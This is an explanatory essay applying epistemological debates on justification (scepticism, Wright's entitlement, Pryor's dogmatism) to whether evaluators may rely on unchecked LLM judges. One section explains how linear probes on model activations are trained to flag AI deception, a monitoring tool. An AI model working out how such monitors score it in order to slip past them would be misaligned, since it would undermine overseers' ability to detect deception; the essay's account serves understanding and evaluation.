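# Must an evaluator believe a method is valid before relying on it?

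## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and what makes a belief justified, have long disputed whether a person may believe what a source indicates before having any reason to think the source accurate. They have mostly argued about the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* sets out the sceptical argument at the centre of the dispute. Its first main premise is that beliefs based on perceptual appearances are unjustified unless the believer has a good reason to think the appearances accurate. The second is that nobody has such a reason, because any evidence that the senses are accurate would have to come through the senses. Much the same argument applies to fuel gauges, medical tests and the software that now grades the output of AI systems. All of these are methods, which here means procedures,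 instruments or sources whose output people take as an answer to a question.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a chatbot performs. The evaluator has 1,000 of its answers but no time to read them, and so gives them to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade an AI system's outputs. The judge marks 600 answers acceptable and 400 unacceptable. Nobody has compared this judge's verdicts with human ones, but the evaluator has heard nothing against this judge in particular. May the evaluator believe that about 600 of the answers are acceptable?

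Evaluators are often in this position. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) surveyed papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 679 that used an LLM judge. Of these, 254 (37.4%) reported comparing the judge with human verdicts. Another 179 had collected both kinds of verdict but reported no comparison. The survey team used language models to read the papers, and on a sample of 90, human annotators agreed with the model 88.9% of the time about whether a comparison was there. The count covers only what papers report, and some evaluators who reported no comparison may have relied on a check that someone else had published.

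Relying on a method here means believing its output because the method gave it, which is stronger than acting on the output. An evaluator who reads the 400 rejected answers first, in case the judge was right about them, acts on the judge's verdicts without having to believe any of them.

### How an LLM judge and a probe reach a verdict

An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions, called the prompt. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes a typical one. It tells the model to act as a fair judge and provides the instruction that the chatbot received, the chatbot's response, and a rubric, which sets out scoring levels and the explicit criteria a response must meet for each. The model must write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give a whole-number score from 0 to 4. To sort responses into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the evaluator picks a cut-off and,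 for instance, counts scores of 3 and above as acceptable.

This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one response at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two other common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided scoring, the judge also sees a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where its own knowledge may be poor. The judge can give a rationale in any of these formats, and a good rationale is persuasive. But the rationale comes from the same method as the score, so it can't serve as an outside check on the score.

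A probe works quite differently. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Take the activations at one layer of the model, at one point in the text, and write them as a vector *h*. A linear probe has a vector of learned weights *w*, of the same length, and a constant *b*. Its score is

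*w*·*h* + *b*,

that is, each activation times its weight, all added up, plus the constant. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. With three activations *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), weights *w* = (1.5, 1, −2) and *b* = 0.2, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and a threshold of 1 would produce a flag. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries. A lower threshold catches more of the deceptive texts, at the price of flagging more honest ones.

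To set the weights, researchers collect texts that they have already labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations for each, and fit *w* and *b* so that the scores separate the two groups. Training a probe this way therefore requires labels, whereas running an LLM judge does not. The labels let researchers measure how well the probe does on texts like those in the training set, but it may not do as well on the texts an evaluator later gives it.

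### Validity and consistency

A method is valid if it is right often enough about what people use it to find out, in the conditions in which they use it. How often is enough depends on how much the answer matters. Evaluators sometimes divide validity into two parts, both of which a valid method needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes construct validity, which is whether an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world.

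The evaluator with the 1,000 answers can't tell from the judge's 600 acceptances how many answers are acceptable, because nobody has measured the judge's error rates. Suppose (the rates are invented) that the judge accepts 90% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones. If *A* is the true number of acceptable answers, the judge should accept about 0.9*A* + 0.2(1,000 − *A*) answers. Setting this equal to 600 gives *A* ≈ 571, close to the judge's own count. If the judge instead accepts 95% of acceptable answers and half of unacceptable ones, then 0.95*A* + 0.5(1,000 − *A*) = 600, and *A* ≈ 222.

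Consistency is much easier to measure. A method is consistent if it gives the same output when someone repeats it. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* ran each of two judge models 30 times on each of 1,000 prompts and responses, which shows how much the scores vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that scores can vary even when the evaluator turns off the random element in the model's choice of words. A linear probe always gives the same score for the same activations, and it would do so even if its weights were nonsense.

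The word "reliable" causes confusion because philosophers usually use it to mean valid, while testing theorists use it to mean consistent. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable in the testing theorist's sense but not in the philosopher's.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of language models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, illustrates the gap between agreement and validity. Three LLM judges and three human annotators scored the same legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the agreement coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers concluded that the judges shared a pattern of their own. That seems right, though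 annotators who agree so little are a poor standard for comparison, and noise in their average score would also lower the correlations. An evaluator who had only the three judges would have found their agreement reassuring, but could not have told whether it came from a shared insight or a shared mistake. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) makes the same point about single judges, noting that without tests for bias, consistent scores may reflect real quality or an unnoticed, consistent error.

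To tell these apart, an evaluator needs reference labels, which are verdicts from an independent source, usually people, to check the method against. Of the ways to get these labels, the healthcare review rates most highly having experts write or annotate the correct outputs themselves, because this provides an independent standard to compare the judge's scores with. It considers having experts look over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards weaker.

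### Justification and what defeats it

In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira distinguish two things philosophers may mean when they ask whether a belief is justified. A person has justification *for a proposition* when they have sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not they believe it. A person *justifiedly believes* it when they also believe it because of those reasons, in an appropriate way. Silva and Oliveira illustrate the difference with John Turri's case of two jurors, who know the same damning evidence and conclude from it that the defendant is guilty. One sees that the evidence makes guilt likely, while the other accepts that it does on the basis of a tea-leaf reading. Both have justification for the proposition that the defendant is guilty, but only the first justifiedly believes it.

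An evaluator can have justification for believing that the judge is valid without believing it. Suppose a colleague has sent round a careful comparison of the judge with human graders, and the evaluator has read the results but never concluded that the judge is valid. If the evaluator then comes to believe this because the judge's maker is famous, the belief isn't based on the comparison that justifies it.

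Justifications can also be ordered. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) calls one justification antecedent to another when the first does not rest on the second or beg the question in its favour. The order is one of support, not time. Pryor's example is a driver whose fuel gauge appears to read "E" but who suspects, for no good reason, that the gauge is a hallucination. The driver forms no belief about the gauge or the tank, but still has justification for believing that the tank is empty. That justification rests on justification for believing that the gauge reads "E".

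Prior justification for a method is justification for thinking the method valid that does not itself rest on the method's outputs. If people grade 200 of the 1,000 answers next week and their grades match the judge's, the evaluator gets prior justification, even though they did the grading after the judge had finished. The comparison uses the judge's verdicts only as facts about what the judge did, without assuming that any of them is correct. If the evaluator had asked the same judge last year whether its grades were accurate, the judge's answer would not count as prior justification, even though it came earlier.

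Most of the justification in this debate is also *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a source would otherwise give. Some defeaters are evidence against the conclusion, as when the evaluator reads fifty of the accepted answers and finds most of them wrong. Others are reasons to doubt the method, as when the evaluator learns that the judge gives high marks to blank answers. The second kind doesn't show how many of the 1,000 answers are good, but it removes the judge's count as a reason to believe any particular number.

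The last distinction is between internalism and externalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists about justification hold that two thinkers who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs. "Internal" can cover a thinker's whole mental life or only what the thinker can access by reflection. Externalists hold that two evaluators with identical information and reasoning could still differ in what they are justified in believing, because one has a good judge and the other a bad one.

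### Belief in validity, or justification for it

In these terms, the question of whether an evaluator must believe a method is valid before relying on it is two questions. The first is whether the evaluator must hold that belief. The second is whether the evaluator must have justification for it, whether or not they hold the belief.

Few philosophers say yes to the first question. The nearest thing to such a demand is a principle called KR, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes from Stewart Cohen. It says that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. Knowing something normally includes believing it, so KR, read literally, requires the person to believe that the source is reliable. But *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists nine well-known epistemologists who reject KR, among them Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick, Ernest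 Sosa and Pryor. On the other side, Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, holds that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable require each other. Even Steup doesn't require the knowledge of reliability to come first, because on this view the two support each other at the same time.

There are good reasons to doubt that an evaluator must believe a method is valid before relying on it. Small children seem to learn about the world by looking at it, though they have no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. The requirement is also too easy to meet to be worth imposing, since a gullible evaluator who thinks every judge is valid would always meet it.

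Most philosophers who make a demand therefore put it in terms of justification. The sceptic's principle, as Pryor states it, requires antecedent justification for believing that one is not in a situation, such as a dream, that would make one's experience misleading. It does not require anyone to have formed that belief, or to infer what they see from it. For the 1,000 answers, the principle would require the evaluator to have reasons, independent of the judge, for thinking that the judge isn't systematically misleading. The main positions disagree on this version of the question.

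### Four answers

The sceptic holds that the evaluator needs prior justification and that nobody can have it, so the evaluator should not believe the figure of 600 or, on the most general form of the view, much else. The conservative agrees that the evaluator needs prior justification, or some other prior warrant, but thinks that people often have it. One such warrant is what Crispin Wright calls entitlement, a rational right to trust without evidence. The dogmatist, also called a liberal, holds that some sources, especially perception, justify belief without any prior justification unless there is a defeater. The externalist holds that justification can depend on facts the believer need not be aware of, so it may be enough that the judge is valid.

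Pryor himself calls the position "dogmatist", and the word is not meant as an insult. He defends the position only for perception, and someone can accept it there while denying that it extends to grading software.

Dogmatists and externalists both excuse some people from having to justify their trust in advance, but they disagree about whether the trusted process must be reliable. A dogmatist about perception counts a perceptual belief as *prima facie* justified whether or not perception is reliable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On Goldman's externalist view, the process behind the belief must be reliable, though the believer need not know that it is.

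Suppose two evaluators each use a judge that they haven't checked and have no reason to doubt. The first judge is accurate, but the second gives high marks to anything long and confident. If permission to believe a judge depends only on having no reason for doubt, and if that rule extends to LLM judges at all, both evaluators may believe their judges' results. If it depends only on whether the judge is in fact valid, just the first evaluator may. Now suppose the first evaluator receives a convincing but mistaken report that the judge is broken. The evaluator has a defeater and loses the dogmatist's permission, even though the judge is as valid as before. Many externalists would withdraw their permission too, but because validity alone doesn't rule out defeaters, they have to add a separate condition to do so. Goldman, for one, requires that the believer have no reasons to think the process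 unreliable.

The two permissions also differ in how an evaluator could find out whether they apply. The evaluator can check for reasons to doubt the judge by reviewing what they already know about it, but they would need reference labels to learn whether it is valid. If the judge did well against those labels, the evaluator would have the prior justification that the externalist said was unnecessary.

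## The case for requiring justification first: the sceptic and the conservative

Suppose someone asks the evaluator with the 1,000 answers whether the judge is any good. Nobody has checked it, so the honest reply is "I have no idea". The evaluator then reports that about 600 of the answers are acceptable, because the judge accepted that many. The two statements don't contradict each other, but it is hard to see how a sensible person could stand by both.

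Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls the principle behind this complaint Credibility Requires Apparent Reliability. Under this principle, a person is justified in trusting a source's testimony only if they have prior justification for thinking the source reliable. "Testimony" here includes instrument readings, and to trust it is to rely on it. The argument for the principle is that anyone who trusts a source treats it as a guide to the truth, so if they don't also believe it is reliable, their use of the source conflicts with their opinion of it.

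This argument doesn't establish the whole principle. The evaluator could end the conflict by becoming confident in the judge because its maker is famous, but that would be no improvement, so the confidence has to be justified. It doesn't yet follow that the justification must be prior, because the conflict would also disappear if the judge's own verdicts could somehow justify confidence in it.

### The tape measure

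In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), Crispin Wright sets out an argument for requiring justification first, on the sceptic's behalf. Suppose a man measures the edge of his desk and gets 1.75 metres. He can't rationally regard this evidence as stronger than his independent grounds for thinking that he measured to the right tolerances, used a properly calibrated tape and read it carefully. If he has no idea whether the tape has stretched, he has no idea whether the desk is 1.75 metres long. The grounds have to be independent because measuring again with the same tape would give the same result whether or not it had stretched.

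The evaluator is in the same position. The judge's count of 600 is no stronger as evidence than the evaluator's grounds for thinking the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Running the judge again would not strengthen those grounds.

The sceptic then applies the argument to dreaming. Any test for being awake is a procedure that someone has to carry out. The evidence it provides can be no stronger than the person's grounds for thinking that they carried it out rather than dreamed that they did. So to get evidence that they are awake, they would already need grounds for thinking so.

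The argument applies to ordinary cases as well as to dreams. Wright imagines counting the books on an office shelf and getting 26. The count is only as good as the grounds for thinking that the counter's memory was working and that no books came into or went out of existence unnoticed. Most people who count books have done nothing to establish either.

### KR, and the problem of the criterion

Cohen's KR similarly requires that a person know a source is reliable in order to gain knowledge from it. KR therefore rules out what Cohen calls "basic knowledge", which, as *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* explains, is knowledge that a person gets from a source before knowing that the source is reliable.

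However, KR does not specify an order. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, this lets coherentists accept it. They think beliefs become knowledge by fitting together well enough, so a person could come to know what a source indicates and that the source is reliable at the same moment. James Van Cleve objects that this person may go through exactly the same steps as someone who ignores KR, so the knowledge is no harder to get. To exclude this, a defender of the demand has to strengthen KR to require that a person first know the source is reliable, independently of anything they know through it.

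The strengthened principle leads straight to an ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion. The Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity noticed that people disagree about everything, and that settling a disagreement requires a criterion for telling true beliefs from false ones. But people also disagree about the criterion. If a criterion is a reliable source of beliefs, the problem consists of two premises:

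1. A person can know that a belief from source *K* is true only if they first know that *K* is reliable.
2. A person can know that *K* is reliable only if they first know that some beliefs from *K* are true.

Each kind of knowledge has to come before the other, so nobody can have either.

A second source doesn't remove the problem. If people grade the same answers, the evaluator can check the judge's verdicts without relying on the judge, but premise 1 applies to the graders too. The evaluator must first know that they are reliable, perhaps from their past work, and must then know that whoever assessed that work was reliable. Sources are limited, so the evaluator eventually has to return to one already used. In practice the chain probably ends with somebody's eyesight and memory, and the same problem arises for those.

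The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid denied premise 2. He took it as self-evident that our faculties are reliable, and held that we know this directly, through a faculty he called common sense. If we also know through common sense that common sense is reliable, the strengthened principle requires us to have known this already. Reid's view is at least coherent under Cohen's original KR, but it relies on common sense to establish that common sense is reliable.

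### The sceptic's principle about justification

An evaluator could reply that requiring a judge to have knowledge is too demanding, and that being justified in believing the figure of 600 would be useful enough. Pryor, who is not a sceptic, works out how the sceptic should answer.

The usual sceptical argument is that people can't know anything through their senses unless they know that an evil demon isn't deceiving them, and that they can't know this. The argument becomes weak if "know" is replaced with "be justified in believing". Even if people can't know for sure that there is no demon, it seems reasonable to believe there is none when nothing suggests otherwise. Pryor therefore constructs an argument that doesn't begin by assuming that such beliefs are unjustified.

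The sceptic's main principle is the "Skeptical Principle about Justification" (SPJ). Under SPJ, to have justification for believing *p* from grounds *E*, a person needs antecedent justification for rejecting every hypothesis *q* that is "bad" relative to *E* and *p*. That antecedent justification can't rest on whatever justification *E* provides for *p*.

Pryor offers two accounts of a bad hypothesis and leaves the sceptic to choose:

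- It is incompatible with *p*, but if it were true the person would still have the same grounds. A visitor to the zoo believes that the animal in the pen is a zebra. If it were a mule painted with stripes, it would look the same.
- It would undermine the grounds. Someone who dreams of having hands may well have hands. But if they learned that they were dreaming, they would no longer have reason to trust what they seem to see.

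A sceptic can raise both kinds of hypothesis about an unchecked judge. One, like the painted mule, is that a particular accepted answer is wrong and the judge accepted it for its confident tone. The other, more like the dream, is that the judge accepts anything long. In that case, 600 of the answers might still be acceptable, but the judge's count would no longer be a reason to think so.

SPJ covers only bad hypotheses because a principle covering everything that a belief implies would make it impossible to learn anything by deduction. A person would need antecedent justification for the conclusion before they could use the premises.

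The sceptic adds the premise that any justification for believing that no demon is deceiving us rests partly on things we perceive. Suppose a woman has justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her. It then rests partly on her justification for some perceptual belief, such as that there is a table in front of her. Under SPJ, she has justification for that belief only if she can reject the demon on grounds that don't depend on it. She has no such grounds, so neither her belief about the table nor her belief that there is no demon is justified. Under SPJ, all her other perceptual beliefs are therefore unjustified too.

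The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises. Most of its critics, including dogmatists and some externalists, reject SPJ. Conservatives keep SPJ, or something close to it, and reject the added premise.

### Why the order matters

This argument depends on the word "antecedent", as Pryor shows with a passage from Barry Stroud. Stroud argues that if knowing that one isn't dreaming is a condition for knowing anything about the world, nobody can meet it. To meet the condition, a person would have to know the result of some test for dreaming. But that result is a fact about the world, which they could know only if they had already met the condition.

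Pryor points out that this doesn't follow if the condition is only a necessary one. If *C* is the condition and *q* is the test result, Stroud's premises are that *C* holds only if the person knows *q*, and that the person knows *q* only if *C* holds. Together they imply that *C* holds if and only if the person knows *q*, which allows both to be true. If Ann will come to dinner only if Ben comes, and Ben only if Ann comes, they can both come. But if each refuses to enter the house until the other is inside, neither will get in.

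Stroud's conclusion therefore requires the second kind of arrangement, in which a person must *already* know that they aren't dreaming. Pryor calls this a precondition. KR and its strengthened form differ in the same way as the two arrangements. This difference also explains how Steup can avoid scepticism while holding that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable require each other.

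An evaluator can easily meet a requirement for prior justification when using an LLM judge, because comparing the judge's grades with human grades can supply that justification. The requirement leads to scepticism only for sources that nobody can check without using them, as seems to be the case with the senses taken together. An evaluator can therefore accept it for LLM judges without becoming a sceptic about perception, but someone who thinks it holds for every source needs an answer to the sceptic.

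### How the conservative answers the sceptic

Pryor lists several ways of rejecting the sceptic's added premise. Some philosophers think there is a general rational presumption that our senses work, which holds until something defeats it. Others argue that we can tell, even before we look at the world, that experiences as orderly as ours are unlikely to come from dreams or demons. A third group argues that God exists and wouldn't give us grossly unreliable senses. Pryor finds none of these fully convincing.

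Wright answers that the sceptic's argument has a gap. It shows, at most, that nobody can get evidence that they aren't dreaming. The sceptic needs to show that nobody has any warrant for discounting the possibility, where warrant is whatever makes it rational to accept something. If there is a kind of warrant that doesn't consist of evidence, a person can meet the sceptic's demand without having checked anything. Wright calls this kind of warrant entitlement.

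The main argument that people have such warrants is that checking must stop somewhere. A man who doubts his eyesight can visit an optician, but when he reads the optician's report, he takes for granted that his eyes are working then. If he ought to check the presuppositions of every inquiry, he ought to check those of the check as well, and so on. Unless he can expect to reach safer presuppositions than those he began with, the checking has no natural end and gives him no more security. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry can't require people to check every presupposition.

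From this Wright develops a definition of what he calls entitlement of cognitive project. A cognitive project is any attempt to find something out. Something is a presupposition of the project if doubting it in advance would rationally commit a person to doubting that the project is worthwhile or competently done. A person is entitled to a presupposition if it meets two further conditions:

- (i) There is no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue.
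- (ii) Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and any attempt to justify those would do the same, without end.

Condition (i) is close to the dogmatist's rule that we may trust a source until a defeater turns up. Condition (ii) makes Wright's view much more demanding. Wright also suggests, in passing, that a result need only be as well supported as the presuppositions the inquirer has some specific misgiving about. By that suggestion, someone could use any tape measure from a drawer as long as nothing seemed wrong with it. Wright's definition is stricter and would not allow this, because they could compare the tape with a better one.

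An entitlement is a right to trust a presupposition, not a right to believe it. Wright grants, at least for the sake of argument, that rational belief needs evidence, and there is no evidence for the presupposition. But trusting it is more than acting as if it were true. Someone who is undecided about whether their eyes are working can put on boots as if it were snowing, but can't rationally conclude from how it looks outside that it is snowing. Likewise, an evaluator who is undecided about the judge can act on its verdicts but can't rationally believe them.

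A small child who has never thought about eyesight can still have an entitlement. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, explains that Wright compares entitlements to civil rights, which people have whether or not they have heard of them. An adult may have to notice what their perceptual beliefs take for granted, but only when somebody challenges those beliefs.

### Is there an entitlement to trust an unchecked judge?

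Wright does not discuss LLM judges, but he does consider someone who tries to predict the winners of the next day's races at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. This project presupposes that the dice are some guide to the results. There is no entitlement to presuppose this, most obviously because everyone has reason to think it false, so it fails condition (i). Wright thinks the more basic reason is that it fails condition (ii), because anyone can compare the dice with the races, and watching a race is a more secure way to find out who won than rolling dice.

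The evaluator therefore seems to have no entitlement to trust the unchecked judge. This inference from Wright's text depends on the assumption that careful human grades are a more secure guide to whether answers are acceptable than an untested judge. If they are, and people can grade a sample, an attempt to justify trust in the judge could rest on those grades rather than lead to an endless series of equally doubtful presuppositions. Condition (ii) then fails, even though the evaluator meets condition (i), having heard nothing against the judge.

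A shortage of money or time doesn't affect whether an evaluator has an entitlement, because condition (ii) concerns how secure the presuppositions of a check would be. An evaluator who can't afford to pay graders may have a good excuse for not checking the judge, and can still act on its verdicts, but the excuse doesn't give them an entitlement.

An evaluator who does collect human grades relies on entitlements of a different sort. To compare those grades with the judge's verdicts, they must trust their eyesight when they read the spreadsheet and their memory of which column is which. Wright's conditions seem to allow this trust without evidence, since any check on eyesight or memory would use eyesight or memory. So a conservative of Wright's kind has a principled reason to require evidence for the judge but not for eyesight or memory.

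The inference is weaker where human grades are poor. The human annotators in the legal-reasoning study hardly agreed with one another about comprehensiveness, so it isn't obvious that their verdicts were more secure than the judges'. If no better source exists, condition (ii) looks easier to satisfy. That would be perverse, because people would have more right to trust a method the harder it was to check.

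Wright sees a version of this problem. Suppose a philosopher claims to have a special faculty for perceiving other possible worlds, which are cut off from ours in space and time. Any check on the faculty would have to use it again, so nobody can show that it is unreliable. Wright replies that entitlement covers only the proper working of our faculties on a given occasion. It presupposes a settled idea of what those faculties are and what they detect, and can't supply one. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who doesn't know whether a judge detects sound legal reasoning or merely a lawyerly style can't appeal to entitlement to settle the matter, and would lack a warrant until someone found a better check.

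### Is entitlement only practical rationality?

Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright gives us a good practical reason to take some things for granted, but no reason to think them true. As *Epistemic Circularity* reports the objection, Wright shows that we can't inquire at all without taking some things for granted, and that refusing to do so would leave us paralysed. But the sceptic never denied that trusting our senses is practical, only that the resulting beliefs are justified.

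Carrie Jenkins makes the related objection that accepting something is epistemically rational only if the person is responding to the question of whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* illustrates this with a runner. It may be rational for a runner to believe mid-race that she isn't tired, because the belief will stop her slowing down, but that benefit has nothing to do with whether she is tired.

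Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, replies to critics and reassesses a model of entitlement from Hans Reichenbach's work on induction. The model resembles a choice facing a starving Robinson Crusoe, whose island's only food is a strange fruit. Eating the fruit will save him if it is edible and kill him if it is poisonous, but he will starve if he doesn't eat it. Eating is his dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as not eating in every case and better in some.

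Crusoe's goal is practical, but Moretti explains that Wright replaces it with the epistemic goal of having many true beliefs. If our senses are reliable, we will gain many true beliefs only if we trust them. If they are unreliable, we will have few true beliefs whatever we do. So trust is the dominant strategy for gaining true beliefs, and the reason for it is no longer merely practical.

Nikolaj Pedersen found a flaw in this argument. People want to avoid false beliefs as well as have true ones. If our senses are unreliable, trusting them will give us many false beliefs, which we would avoid by withholding trust. Trust then does worse in one of the two cases, so it isn't dominant.

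Pedersen later proposed a repair that adds two goals. One is to have beliefs that cohere with each other. The other is to have beliefs that a person could coherently regard as the product of a search for truth, which requires accepting their presuppositions. People can achieve both even if a demon is deceiving them, because both depend only on how their own attitudes fit together. The table gives one point for each goal achieved, following Moretti's simplified version of the calculation.

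| Goals that count | Strategy | Senses reliable | Senses unreliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and avoiding error | Trust the senses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Truth and avoiding error | Withhold trust | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | Trust the senses | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All four | Withhold trust | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With all four goals, trust scores higher in both cases. But as Moretti points out, many epistemologists think that coherence is valuable only because it helps us to get true beliefs and avoid false ones. For them only the upper half of the table counts, and the result is a tie. This assumes that the two cases are equally likely. If *x* is the probability that our senses are reliable, trust scores 2*x* on average and withholding trust scores 1. Trust is therefore better only when *x* is above one half, and the sceptic's original question was whether we have any right to assume that it is.

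Pedersen's repair answers Pritchard because the goals are epistemic. But it gives credit on two counts to a person whose beliefs about the world are nearly all false. Few evaluators would want a coherent set of false beliefs about 1,000 answers. Pedersen also does not think the argument saves Wright's theory as it stands. If the argument works, it shows that entitlement is ordinary justification by good consequences, not a special kind of warrant without evidence.

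### Whether the risk spreads

Even if entitlements exist and are epistemic, it is unclear how trust without evidence could support properly justified beliefs. Wright calls this the problem of leaching and compares it to rising damp. Moretti adapts a proof by Roger White to state the problem in terms of probability.

Let *E* be everything a person seems to remember, and let *P* be the claim that all of it happened. Let *R* be the hypothesis that the world sprang into existence a moment ago, complete with these apparent memories, and let *C* be the denial of *R*. The proof has three steps:

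- *R* would explain *E*, so learning *E* makes *R* at least slightly more probable. It therefore makes *C* less probable: Pr(*C* | *E*) < Pr(*C*).
- *P* can't be true unless *C* is, so *P* is never more probable than *C*: Pr(*P* | *E*) ≤ Pr(*C* | *E*).
- Therefore Pr(*P* | *E*) < Pr(*C*).

So even after we have the evidence, accepting *P*, a belief about the past, is at least as risky as accepting the presupposition *C* was beforehand.

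The same calculation works for the lax judge imagined earlier, which accepts 95% of acceptable answers and half of unacceptable ones. Suppose half of all answers are acceptable. Before the judge sees an answer, the probability that the answer is unacceptable and the judge will accept it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability that this won't happen is 0.75. Once the judge accepts the answer, the probability that it is acceptable is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25), or about 0.66, which is lower than 0.75, as the proof requires.

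Wright replies to the leaching problem that the risk affects a person's claim to have good evidence for a belief, while the belief itself may still rest on good evidence. Moretti doesn't think this works, at least in cases like the one about memory. The proof alone doesn't show that *P* is risky, because *C* might have been very probable to begin with. But if Wright says that a person may rationally be very confident of *C* without evidence, the entitlement is hard to distinguish from a right to believe *C*, and Wright was unwilling to claim that right.

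Martin Davies thinks Wright goes wrong earlier, in agreeing that people need a positive warrant for their presuppositions. As *Epistemic Entitlement* explains, everyone accepts that a person with good reason to think they are a brain in a vat would lose their warrant for believing that they have hands. Wright and the sceptic both conclude that the person needs a warrant for thinking that they aren't a brain in a vat. Davies replies that this doesn't follow, since a belief can depend on the absence of doubt about something without depending on any support for it. People may be entitled not to bother about the question. If so, the conservative has conceded more to the sceptic than necessary.

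## The dogmatist: permission where there is no reason for doubt

Dogmatists hold that someone who seems to see an apple on the table may believe it is there without any warrant, earned or unearned, for thinking that their eyes are working. Pryor develops this idea from G. E. Moore, who in 1939 gave a famously short proof of the external world: here is one hand, here is another, so external objects exist. Moore admitted that he couldn't prove the premises but said he knew them anyway. Few people have found the proof satisfying, but Pryor thinks Moore was right that a person can know something without having any argument for it that a sceptic would accept.

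Pryor aims to satisfy non-sceptics that perceptual beliefs can be justified, which is a more modest goal than converting the sceptic. To do this, Pryor looks for a premise in the sceptic's argument that we can reasonably give up, and rejects SPJ, the demand for antecedent justification.

### Immediate justification

Pryor holds that whenever a person has an experience as of *p*'s being the case, they thereby have immediate *prima facie* justification for believing *p*.

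An experience "as of" a hand is one that represents a hand as being there, whether or not there is one. The person only has to have the experience, and need not notice that they are having it. Similarly, someone who justifiably believes that it is cold and wet has justification for believing that it is cold, without first noticing that they believe it is cold and wet.

Justification is immediate if it doesn't rest on justification for believing anything else. The driver's justification for thinking the tank is empty is not immediate, because it rests on justification for believing that the gauge reads "E" and on some knowledge of cars. This is true even if the driver thinks "empty" instantly, because "immediate" describes where the justification comes from, not how fast the belief forms. Immediately justified beliefs can still be false. For example, people normally know why they did something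 without needing evidence, but they are sometimes wrong.

The justification is only *prima facie*, but defeating it takes the ordinary kind of evidence that a scientist or a person in the street would use. A sceptic's argument isn't evidence of that kind. If a ticker tape with the words "You are a brain in a vat" ran across the bottom of someone's visual field, they would need independent grounds for dismissing the message before they could trust their eyes again. Until something like that happens, they don't need such grounds, or even justification for believing that there are no defeaters.

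If perceptual justification is immediate, it does not rest even partly on a right to dismiss the possibility that we are dreaming or deceived by a demon, so the obvious reason for accepting SPJ disappears. Pryor admits that SPJ could still be true. A sceptic might say that people need antecedent justification for dismissing the demon even though their perceptual justification doesn't rest on it, but it is hard to see why anyone would insist on that.

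### The case for the view

Pryor's positive argument is brief. If someone asks what justifies your belief that there are hands in front of you, you will probably answer that you can simply see them. You don't seem to need a premise about your experience or about how well your eyes work. Pryor proposes that we accept this natural view until an objection forces us to abandon it.

Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, defends the same view but thinks this argument for it fails. Conservatives agree that Moore is justified because it looks to him as if he has hands, but add that he needs independent reason to think he isn't being deceived. Silins therefore considers the full conservative answer, which is that it looks to Moore as if he has hands and he has good reason to believe that no demon is deceiving him. The second half seems irrelevant to a question about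 hands. This is a better argument for the view, but not a strong one, because an explanation can leave out something necessary. People explain a fire by mentioning the match and not the oxygen, though the fire depended on both.

Dogmatists also need to say why experiences justify beliefs when other mental pictures don't. In *Looks and Perceptual Justification*, McGrath (2018) describes someone who has just seen a brown table and then, with closed eyes, pictures it as red. Picturing it this way gives them no reason to think that the table is red. Pryor says that experiences, unlike imagination, have a "phenomenal force" that makes us feel as if we can tell that something is true just by having them. Pryor concedes that this force is hard to explain. It is not the same as accuracy, and Pryor believes, but does not argue, that experiences would justify beliefs however unreliable they were.

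### Children and other unreflective believers

In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright imagines a six-year-old, Sophie, who can see that her bedroom is untidy and that the cat is asleep in its basket. Sophie can't yet form the thought that her visual system is working properly, let alone find reasons for it. Most of us would still say her beliefs are justified. Wright is not a dogmatist, but he considers judgements like this the most impressive evidence for dogmatism.

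Sophie couldn't defend her beliefs against a sceptic, but Pryor thinks this doesn't matter, because being justified is different from being able to show that one is. Pryor quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a little child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack.

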